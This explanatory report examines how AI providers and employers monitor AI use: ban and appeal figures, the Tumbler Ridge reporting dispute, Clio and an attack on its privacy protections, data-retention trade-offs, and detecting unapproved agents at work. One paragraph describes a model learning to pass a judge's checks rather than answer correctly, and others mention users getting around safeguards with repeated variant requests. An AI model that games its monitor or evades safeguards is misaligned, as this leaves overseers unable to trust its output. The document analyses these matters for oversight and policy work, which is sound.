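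An almost eightfold increase in bans within half a year does not mean that harmful use grew as much. Anthropic also bans accounts for being created from an unsupported country or for other breaches of its terms of service. One operator can open thousands of accounts, and, as with incident databases, better detection raises the count even if behaviour stays the same.

Appeals give some information about mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans in that period. In the second half of 2024, it overturned 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or about 4% of appeals. The higher success rate could mean the company was banning people less carefully, or had become more willing to correct its mistakes.

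The share of bans that were wrong probably lies between 0.4% and 11%. The higher figure is an overestimate for all bans because people who know they broke the rules may not bother to appeal, while the lower figure is an underestimate because some people with a good case give up. A provider could estimate the share directly by having reviewers rejudge 2,000 randomly chosen bans without knowing the original reason.

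Counts of child-safety reports also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's figure. In its report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI explains that several reports may concern the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. The two companies also differ in number of users and in products. The comparison therefore does not show which company has the worse problem or the better detection.

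### Changing the model

Closing an account stops one user, but if the model itself is at fault, the provider has to change the system for everyone. The quickest change is to the system prompt, which takes effect at once, though a determined user may get around it. Adding or retraining a classifier takes longer. Retraining the model takes longest but may solve the problem more thoroughly. Anthropic says it works with its training teams to update reward models, which score a model's answers during training so that it learns to produce more of the good ones. The company also consulted ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how a model should respond to users who mention self-harm. It did not want Claude simply to refuse to talk to them.

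Providers should also turn every confirmed failure into a test for the next version. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues recommend comparing results from before and after release to find which tests failed to predict real behaviour. Some of the pipelines that Nirujan and colleagues describe automatically block an update that falls short of a set threshold.

Correcting a model can create new failures. A model trained to avoid one dangerous answer about medicines may begin to refuse harmless questions about paracetamol. The provider therefore also has to test harmless requests on similar topics and monitor the refusal rate after the update.

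Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable. NIST's participants raised Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. If the provider rewards a model whenever the judge finds no fault, the model may learn to write answers that pass the judge's checks rather than correct ones. The judge's scores would then improve while the true failure rate stayed the same or rose. A sensible precaution is to keep one judge and one set of human grades entirely out of training and compare their results with those of the judge used in training.

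### Who acts on an alarm

In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not notifying the police. Victims and their families have sued. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a separate lawsuit that the province filed in September.

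In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a newspaper column on the case, the South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (정, 2026) writes that both sides accept that OpenAI suspended the account and decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended a call and that management chose only to suspend the account. OpenAI replies that the conversations did not meet its higher internal standard for informing the police, and denies that a particular executive took part in the decision. No court has yet established how specific the threats were or whether a call would have prevented the killings.

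Detection worked, so the dispute is about what the company did afterwards, which a better classifier would not have settled. Jeong argues that a provider should decide in advance who chooses the response to a threat, and that the choice should depend on how specific the threat is, whether it names a target and how soon it might happen. The provider should also record the reasons in a form that nobody can alter later. Jeong also notes that a company that looks for threats may face more liability than one that never looks, which could discourage monitoring.

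There is a good argument for requiring more evidence before calling the police than before suspending a user. With the classifier from the base-rate example, a provider that reported every alarm would send the police about 105 false reports for each true one. If it reported only the alarms that passed the careful check, it would still send more than two. Each false report could bring armed officers to the home of someone writing a thriller. But a high standard also leaves some real threats unreported, so the provider should review a sample of the cases that fell just below it.

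OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no baseline, so the figure does not show whether it is referring too many cases or too few. It would help to know how many conversations its systems flagged, how many of those were reviewed by a person, and how many referrals the police considered serious. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

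Someone also needs to be responsible for less dramatic alarms. Participants asked Rao and colleagues, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and Nirujan and colleagues found that existing systems rarely connect monitoring signals to a responsible person. If the provider finds 36 faulty outputs in the weekly sample on a Friday evening, an engineer on duty should be able to restore the previous version without waiting for Monday's meeting. Someone else should be responsible for telling deployers, whose products may already have given customers the faulty answers.

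A provider can test this part of the system as it would test a classifier, by planting a realistic threat in the queue at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measuring how long the threat takes to reach someone with the authority to call the police.

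## How can monitoring be reconciled with users' privacy?

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, divorces and legal trouble, so a provider that reads enough conversations to catch the dangerous ones will also read many confidential ones. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which many respondents discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT despite clear reservations about its privacy. Their views on sharing conversations with others depended mainly on conditions such as consent and the removal of personal details.

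Many users may accept some monitoring under the right conditions. To protect privacy, a provider can analyse conversations in bulk and show its staff only the patterns, or it can limit what it stores. Either approach makes some harms harder to find.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns across conversations that no employee has read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

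1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the topic. Ordinary code counts things like the number of messages. The model has instructions to leave out private details, so a man's request for help telling his employer in Leeds about his epilepsy might become "write to an employer about a health condition".
2. Clio converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the conversations into clusters.
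3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes clusters that still contain private information. This includes facts that would identify a very small group, such as a 15-person business.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

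A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not much of an obstacle.

To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test provides less evidence about the narrower clusters, and real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones.

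To test Clio's privacy protections, the team ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. But there were far fewer clusters than conversations. With 100 clusters, for example, finding no leaks would still be consistent with a true leak rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's privacy protections limit how much detail it can extract and may hide some important clusters. Clio also can't find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because one person planning a shooting would not form a cluster.

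When looking for misuse, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The privacy results from the 5,000 conversations do not apply to these runs. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Safety staff also used Clio to find errors in the company's classifiers, which had flagged CVs and Dungeons & Dragons statistics as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

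### Attacks on Clio, and alternatives to it

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, which an attacker can try to subvert. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. An attacker who planted conversations in the data and knew a few basic facts about a target could learn the target's illness in up to 65% of cases. The model that checks for private details failed to detect major leaks.

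Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, considers such an attack possible but impractical. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that an outsider would not know when a study was sampling conversations, and that the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. The target's conversation would also have to be in the sample. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, each conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included.

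Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Their experiment shows that several imperfect safeguards can fail together, though not that Anthropic has leaked anyone's data. The clean result on 5,000 ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence of protection against a deliberate attack.

Google's researchers have developed an alternative with a mathematical guarantee. (Kairouz worked on both the attack and the alternative.) Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen random noise to the analysis. In its basic form, it requires that for any possible result:

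probability of the result with a given record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, and at ε = 1 by at most about 2.7. This guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows. However, the noise added to the results will probably hide a topic that appears in only three conversations out of a million.

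Google has since applied Urania to requests for image generation and editing, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). The researchers could not view the images or conversations themselves. Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about one record but does not reduce it to zero, so their claim that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data is too strong.

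In OpenAI's large study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach. They ran automated classifiers on a representative sample of conversations (about 1.1 million, according to Empirical Economics of AI). The pipeline first removed personal details from the messages (eDiscovery Today, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025).

The classifiers sorted messages into set categories, such as work and non-work. This makes it easy to follow trends, such as the rise in the non-work share from 53% to more than 70%. Clio's main advantage is that it can reveal kinds of use that nobody thought to make a category for, which the classifiers can't. Neither method shows a provider whether the answers were correct or what people did with them.

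### What the provider keeps

Providers can protect privacy by using aggregate analysis to limit what staff see and retention rules to limit what data they keep. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data* says the company will remove a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days. If users have agreed to let the company train models on their chats, it may keep the chats in de-identified form for up to five years.

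If a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. This helps investigators, but since most alarms for rare harms are false, many of the chats it keeps longest could belong to people who did nothing wrong.

For businesses that build on its models, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. Approved customers can get zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests or the model's answers after processing. The customer then becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, and it can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after written notice.

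A provider that retains no data can still use a classifier to check each request as it arrives, but it cannot look back at earlier requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. A provider that recognises the pattern and closes the account after 20 attempts reduces this to about 18%. It could perhaps recognise the pattern by counting alarms per account, without storing any text, but an investigator then could not tell an attacker from a security researcher.

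In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even from customers with zero-retention contracts. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reaffirmed zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests and reports only the type and severity of a problem. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls.

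*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic softened its rule a few weeks later, after discussions with more than 100 business customers. The company is introducing a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer holds the data and decides who reviews flagged activity. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for these models, but eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications until the new system was ready.

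Under both systems, the provider's software still has to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* rightly distinguishes a promise that employees can't see data from a promise that the company's systems can't. Storage also carries a legal risk. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers, because it had never stored their data.

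The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the provider can still do | What it loses | Who else could monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Run classifiers, review flagged chats, look for patterns | Most deleted chats, within 30 days | Usually nobody; sometimes a parent |
| Business account with 30-day logs | The same, for a month | Patterns that develop over several months | The business, from its own logs |
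| Zero retention | Check each request as it arrives | Random samples, later investigation, most patterns across requests | The business |
| Logs held by the customer and scanned by the provider's software | Receive alerts and suspend access | The text it would need to judge an alert | The business, which can read the text |
| Model on the user's own machine | Nothing | Everything, including the power to suspend the user | The machine's owner, or an employer that manages it |

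The provider of a locally run model does not know how many people are using it. A licence can forbid misuse, but the provider has little chance of discovering a breach. If the machine's owner is causing harm, the first outsider who could notice may be the social network, bank or email service that the output reaches.

An organisation that runs a model locally, like the clinic in the earlier example, therefore has to do all its own monitoring. A business with zero retention is in nearly the same position, except that the provider's classifiers will still catch some individual requests.

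### When should a provider alert the police?

The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how much depends on the threshold for reporting a user to the police. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said that human reviewers had considered referring the account to the police but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The attacker also had a second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

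Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. Edelson is a law firm with an interest in the case. OpenAI's letter confirms the human review but does not mention any disagreement.

OpenAI's standard for a referral used to be "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary writes that the company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. According to Tech Times UK,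 British Columbia disputes in its lawsuit that OpenAI carried out the promised reforms.

It is unclear when the new criteria took effect. O'Leary says that OpenAI began refining them with experts "several months ago", but Global News asked for the exact timing and got no answer. If they were in force before the shooting, OpenAI had a chance to reconsider accounts it had already flagged. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon later said the company would review old cases under the new standard, but that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. A provider can conduct such a review only if it still has the conversations, so strict deletion would prevent it.

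There is a good case for a legal duty to report. The provider may be the only party that knows about a plan, and a company that sets its own reporting threshold in private can choose one for its own convenience. A common standard would also keep users from seeking out the provider least likely to report them. US law already requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but that material is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent conversation is usually only a clue about what someone might do.

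That difference leads to many false alarms. In the earlier base-rate example, false alarms outnumbered true ones by more than two to one even after a second, careful check. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that low thresholds could subject users to needless police investigations. He adds that the same standards would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle almost everything people write. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that mandatory reporting would involve surveillance on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's constitutional rights. It also points out that reporting starts only once harm is imminent, whereas safer design might have prevented the danger.

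A duty to report could also discourage people from saying what they think or asking for help. Suppose it leads the police to one attacker a year, but 2,000 people with violent or suicidal thoughts stop mentioning them to a chatbot. The net effect depends on how many of the 2,000 would have calmed down or found help through the conversation, and how many it would have made worse. Nobody has good figures for either. The survey respondents who confided in ChatGPT despite their reservations are some evidence that a duty to report would discourage few people, but they confided without a rule that could send their words to the police.

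On balance, a narrow duty seems better than a broad one. It could apply once a trained reviewer has read a conversation and judged serious violence likely, even if the user has named no date or target. The law would also need to require a minimum level of review, because a provider could otherwise avoid the duty by not reviewing conversations. For a user who is at risk of suicide but threatens nobody else, a local helpline or a contact the user chose in advance will often be a better first step than the police.

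Transparency about the threshold is easier to justify, because it doesn't expose individual conversations. Geist wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of disclosures to the authorities. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot services to be open about their crisis reporting thresholds, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. It would also require protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). But Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* reports that the bill leaves it to later regulation to decide when a company should contact the police. The bill was still a proposal in late September, when The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) described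 media reports suggesting that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. If those reports are right, the model also gave harmful answers, a problem that a reporting duty would not fix.

### Who else could have access?

Usage data would be useful to people outside the AI company that holds it, who may ask questions the company would prefer to avoid. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts. Stanford's team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect other people or are hard to undo.

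The groups were free to publish unfavourable findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, safety, confidentiality and accuracy. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the runs and made the final decision on what data to share. It removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters, covering about 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, because they described how users had got around its safeguards. That is sensible for data that anyone can download, but a safety regulator would be particularly interested in those clusters.

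Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will improve privacy but also hide more unusual uses.

Another weakness of the pilot was that nobody could check the model's labels against the conversations. If a question about what went wrong in each conversation has no option for "nothing", the model will report a fault in every one. The researchers tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording was at fault.

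Researchers and regulators need different kinds of access. Most researchers can work with aggregate results, preferably with differential privacy if the data will be public. A regulator needs to know the provider's thresholds and how many conversations it flagged, reviewed and referred, and needs access to individual cases under legal authority. Bill C-34 would create a commission with powers to audit and inspect. To Do Canada reports that the bill also includes a privacy-preserving way for accredited researchers to obtain certain platform data.

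To check whether the monitoring works, an auditor has to read some actual conversations. The provider could ask users for permission, draw 400 conversations at random from those who consent, and let the auditor read them on a locked-down computer that records every access. The auditor would label the conversations without seeing the model's labels, then publish how often the two sets of labels differed. Users who consent may differ from those who refuse, so the error rate would not be exact for all users, but it would be the first that the provider had not calculated itself.

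## How can an employer find and govern the AI tools its staff use?

No single record shows an employer every AI tool its staff use, even though it usually owns the laptops they work on. It has to combine several partial records, and will still miss some use on private phones.

### What each record shows

| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which AI services company devices contact | The program behind a connection; many laptops away from the office; models that run on the laptop itself |
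| Software inventory | Installed AI products | Scripts that need no installation; whether anyone uses a product |
| Company gateway to models | Every request that passes through it | Every request that goes around it |
| Controls on sensitive data | Attempts to send customer records or source code outside | Data the software does not recognise; photographs of a screen |
| Checks on the device | Running programs, the services they contact, settings and traces of recent use | Private devices; agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud |

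Network monitoring software checks the addresses that company devices contact against a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue covers more than 31,000 applications, but Canale and Soulis point out that it cannot be used to find an application it does not list. An approved application and an employee's own script also look the same in the log if both contact the same provider.

A gateway is a company-run server that passes requests to approved models. It can provide the fullest record, including the text of each request, but only for staff who use it. An employer can compare its logs with the network logs to look for staff who bypass it. If all approved tools go through the gateway and a laptop contacts a model provider directly, someone has probably bypassed it.

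Data loss prevention software inspects content as it leaves a laptop or mail system, and can raise an alert, ask the user for a reason or block the transfer. It is the control most likely to help when a claims handler pastes a medical letter into a chatbot on an office laptop, provided it recognises the letter as medical. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) notes that such software cannot catch a court ruling invented by a chatbot, because nothing sensitive leaves the company.

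New AI features in approved software are easy to miss with any of these methods. One Australian infrastructure leader told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that vendors' references to AI may be "embedded in small text".

### Private accounts and private devices

Netskope, which sells software that monitors and controls cloud use, found that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% during 2025. The share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, and 9% of users switched between the two. In Europe, the share with personal accounts fell further, from 79% to 43%, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*.

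Netskope also reports that the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period, so the number with personal accounts probably rose by about 80% even though their share fell.

When an employee uses a personal AI account on an office laptop, the network logs still record the visit, though a simple list of websites may not show which account the employee used. The logs don't record AI use on a private phone with its own mobile connection. Bello and Hastings describe a US community bank where, in 2026, an employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the event to the US financial regulator, blocked unapproved AI websites and tightened access to data. Tighter access is more useful than blocking websites on the bank's network, because it limits the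 records an employee can upload from any device, including a private phone.

Monitoring employees' personal phones would be hard to justify. In a survey reported by Personnel Today, 83% of respondents found monitoring personal devices intrusive, a higher share than for any other practice.

### Why agents are harder to find than chatbots

Unlike a browser chatbot, which produces text for an employee to use, an agent can run commands, edit files and install software with all the permissions of the employee who started it. It may not open a web page at all, because it can reach a model through a programming interface or an intermediary, or use one on the laptop. An employee can write a simple agent in a few dozen lines of code, so there is no product to list in an inventory. Browser tools can also do more than chat. Gomez (2026), in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, reports that nearly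 75% of AI browser extensions request high or critical permissions.

The Australian leaders reported no unapproved agents in interviews between December 2025 and April 2026, but that may partly reflect poor visibility. One said the organisation found out that staff were building their own document-search systems only when the staff wanted to share them. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half the developers had installed at least one program that gives agents access to tools or data. But developers are not typical employees, and some will have had approval to install these programs.

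Canale and Soulis also argue that agents could make unapproved software multiply, because agents leave behind scripts and automations, some of which are agents themselves. Their model is:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

X(t) is the number of unapproved programs in month t, and A(t) is the number of employees who use unapproved agents. Each of those employees creates ρ programs a month. A fraction φ of the programs are agents, each of which creates σ more programs a month without human involvement. Each month, the company removes or people abandon a share δ of all the programs. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially even when no more employees adopt agents.

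In an illustrative example, σφ is 0.10. If 5% of the programs disappear each month, the total grows by at least 5% a month. Raising the share to 15% stops the growth, but the total still settles at ten programs per employee.

The predicted exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. If agents rarely create other agents, σφ is close to zero and this growth never begins. Even then, a company must find a program before it can deliberately remove it.

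### An experiment in detecting agents

Security software often identifies unknown malware by its behaviour. AI agents keep a connection to a remote service and run commands, but so do many ordinary programs. Canale and Soulis define an agent's "behavioural twin" as the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A rule based only on behaviour must flag both the agent and its twin, or neither.

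Their open-source program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a program contacts. It uses a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services, and adds evidence from settings, installed software and recent use. In November 2026 they tested it on one Windows workstation with 24 short scenarios:

- 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, so that no model answered, and ran harmless commands
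- 3 AI components that are not agents, such as a script that calls a model but has no tools
- 9 harmless workloads, made up of three behavioural twins and six ordinary developer tasks

They repeated the whole set five times with ordinary user rights and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. In the table, a scenario counts as detected if a method flagged it in most runs.

| Method | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
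|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule, scripting programs only | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule, any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation, while Agent Detector flagged none of these. It found ten of the 12 agents in every run and the other two in three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, the tool found 11 of the 12 agents in most runs but always missed one that was active only intermittently.

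These results overstate Agent Detector's accuracy. Canale and Soulis corrected the program after earlier versions wrongly flagged one harmless task and missed four agents, so the five scenarios are no longer independent tests. The scans also began within seconds of each agent's start, when the evidence is freshest, whereas in normal use the program scans once an hour. The nine harmless workloads produced no false alarms, but they were not a random sample of office activity, and even if they had been, that result would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence.

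Agent Detector can miss agents that run only briefly or intermittently, use a service it does not recognise, or run in an isolated environment. In a separate test, it detected an intermittent agent in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. This rate is too low to catch a single upload reliably, but repeated scans are more likely to find regular use. If an employee had such an agent running during one scan every working day, the chance of at least one detection in a week would be about 90%, assuming the scans were independent. The chance would be much lower for AI services that share network addresses with unrelated websites. The catalogue also needs constant updating, and a determined employee with full control of a laptop could evade the program.

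The experiment is good evidence that simple behaviour rules cannot separate agents from ordinary software. No one yet knows how many agents the program would find across a company, or how many employees it would wrongly interrupt.

### Prohibition

Canale and Soulis cite the model by Bello and Hastings as evidence that prohibition alone does not work, because it leaves risk close to the baseline. The model is too weak to support that conclusion. It describes five levels of governance, from a ban at the bottom to continuous monitoring at the top. Each level above the ban uses more of seven types of technical control, such as data loss prevention and web filtering. One of the model's main outputs is the gap in enforceable protection:

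gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven control types in use)

The starting gap is about 0.77, mainly because Bello and Hastings assume that an employer can enforce only a quarter of the protection in existing frameworks when employees use their own accounts. They define prohibition as a written ban without technical controls, so the gap stays at 0.77 under prohibition. With all seven types of control, the gap falls to 0.08.

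The poor result for prohibition therefore follows from how the model defines it. The equation has no terms for training, accountability or how many employees obey the ban. Bello and Hastings acknowledge that the model shows the direction of an effect but does not measure its size, and that they chose the parameters, some from published research. A company that enforced its ban with a web filter would score better, so the result is not an argument against enforced bans.

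There is some evidence that blocking works. Netskope reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI applications. The number of applications it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the average number in use at an organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope credits blocking for the small increase in use, but it sells blocking software, and most people would probably use only a few chatbots even without blocking.

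Its figures also leave out private phones, where several of the Australian leaders expected staff to use blocked tools. One objected that after a ban "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations". All the operators blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice, but only a few tried to block every unapproved tool.

Bans can also harm particular employees. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Generative AI made them more productive and less reliant on sighted colleagues, but employers' policies sometimes kept them from using it. They were also more vulnerable to false output than sighted colleagues. An employer with a ban should be able to grant exceptions quickly, and should help the employees who receive them check the output.

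### Approved tools with logging

An approved tool gives staff less reason to look elsewhere and gives the employer a record of use. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. According to the workers, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and 6% prohibited it. Where the employer did not encourage chatbots, supply one or offer training, 41% of workers had still used one at work, compared with 93% where the employer did all three.

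This is strong evidence that many employees start using AI tools without their employer's help. But the survey didn't measure whether that use was safe, and an approved tool that attracts many new users also creates more output to check.

Netskope's records come closer to measuring safety. The average organisation sent six times as many prompts as a year earlier, while detected violations of data policies doubled to 223 a month, so detected violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Staff may have become more careful as they moved to approved accounts, or detection may have missed a larger share of violations. The second explanation is quite plausible, because half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI applications.

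### Notices without blocking

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool, it shows the employee a notice that names the tool and links to the company's AI policy. The employee has to tick a box, and the program records this but blocks nothing. Canale and Soulis share the Australian leaders' concern about blocking, and argue that most employees act in good faith and need to know which tools they may use.

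Their experiment tested detection but did not test whether the notice changes anyone's behaviour. The notice reappears with every hourly scan while the tool remains on the laptop, which could mean eight interruptions a day, so many employees will probably learn to tick the box without reading the notice.

In an earlier Danish experiment, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024, *The Adoption of ChatGPT*) gave workers information about experts' assessments of ChatGPT. The information changed workers' beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they used ChatGPT, which is a reason for caution about relying on notices. However, the experiment studied adoption rather than compliance, and a notice that names a tool on the employee's own laptop may work better.

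None of these studies compares the three policies by how much harm they prevent. The best choice for most employers is probably to combine approved tools for ordinary work, blocks on services that are unacceptable for any purpose, and notices for everything else. A large company could test part of this by randomly assigning teams to blocking or notices for three months. The company would need an anonymous survey as well as device records, because if a block moved all use to private phones, it would appear from the records to have stopped that use completely.

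### The objection that this is surveillance

Employees can reasonably object to these controls. An hourly record of the AI tools someone runs also shows when that person works, and a log of prompts might include a question about pregnancy or joining a union.

Data protection law allows monitoring under certain conditions. In the UK, guidance from the data protection regulator, ICO (2023), says employers must have a clear purpose and a lawful basis, and must use the least intrusive means of achieving that purpose. They must also explain the monitoring to workers, keep only relevant information and give workers their data on request. If the monitoring is likely to put workers' rights at high risk, the employer also needs a formal impact assessment. The law firm Wiggin adds that employers should seek workers' views in advance unless they have a good reason not to, and that covert monitoring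 is justified only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. The guidance's current web page, ICO's *Employment practices and data protection*, notes that the data protection changes in a 2025 Act are now in force, so older summaries may be out of date.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has similar requirements. Canale and Soulis expect private employers to rely on their legitimate interest in securing their systems rather than on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. For the same reason, ticking the box in their notice does not count as consent.

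Under French labour law, an employer must also tell employees about a monitoring device before the device collects information about them, and a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council. The French regulator generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. Microsoft's tool for finding agents on laptops runs without notifying users, so a French employer would have to inform them separately.

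An employer can find AI tools without reading what people type, which is the best reply to the objection. Agent Detector does not read prompts, conversations or the contents of files. An employer could protect staff further by deleting the findings after 30 days and forbidding managers to use them in performance reviews.

But less intrusive detection also reveals less. A record that a claims handler used an unapproved AI tool does not show whether she uploaded a medical letter or asked for a synonym. To find out, the insurer has to inspect the content or ask her, and asking is usually the better first step. The insurer can then limit automatic inspection to a few kinds of data that would do the most damage if leaked, such as medical and bank details.

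### A workable sequence

The insurer could introduce these controls over about six months, after consulting staff and completing the impact assessment. The periods below are illustrative.

1. Make an inventory. The insurer combines a month of network logs with its software list and a trial of device checks in a few teams. Staff know about the trial, but no notices appear until the insurer has measured the false alarms. It also asks vendors which AI features they have switched on.
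2. Sort uses into risk classes, according to the data involved and what the tool can do. Drafting a job advertisement is low risk, while summarising a medical file is high risk. An agent that can run commands belongs in the high-risk class even if it handles only public information.
3. Approve a tool for each common task before blocking the alternatives. The insurer asks current users what their unapproved tool does better, gives agents only the permissions they need and decides on exceptions within five working days.
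4. Train staff with examples from their own work, such as a spreadsheet that contains no names but does contain claim numbers. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that existing training emphasised sensitive data but rarely mentioned shadow AI, so the insurer should explicitly cover private accounts and phones.
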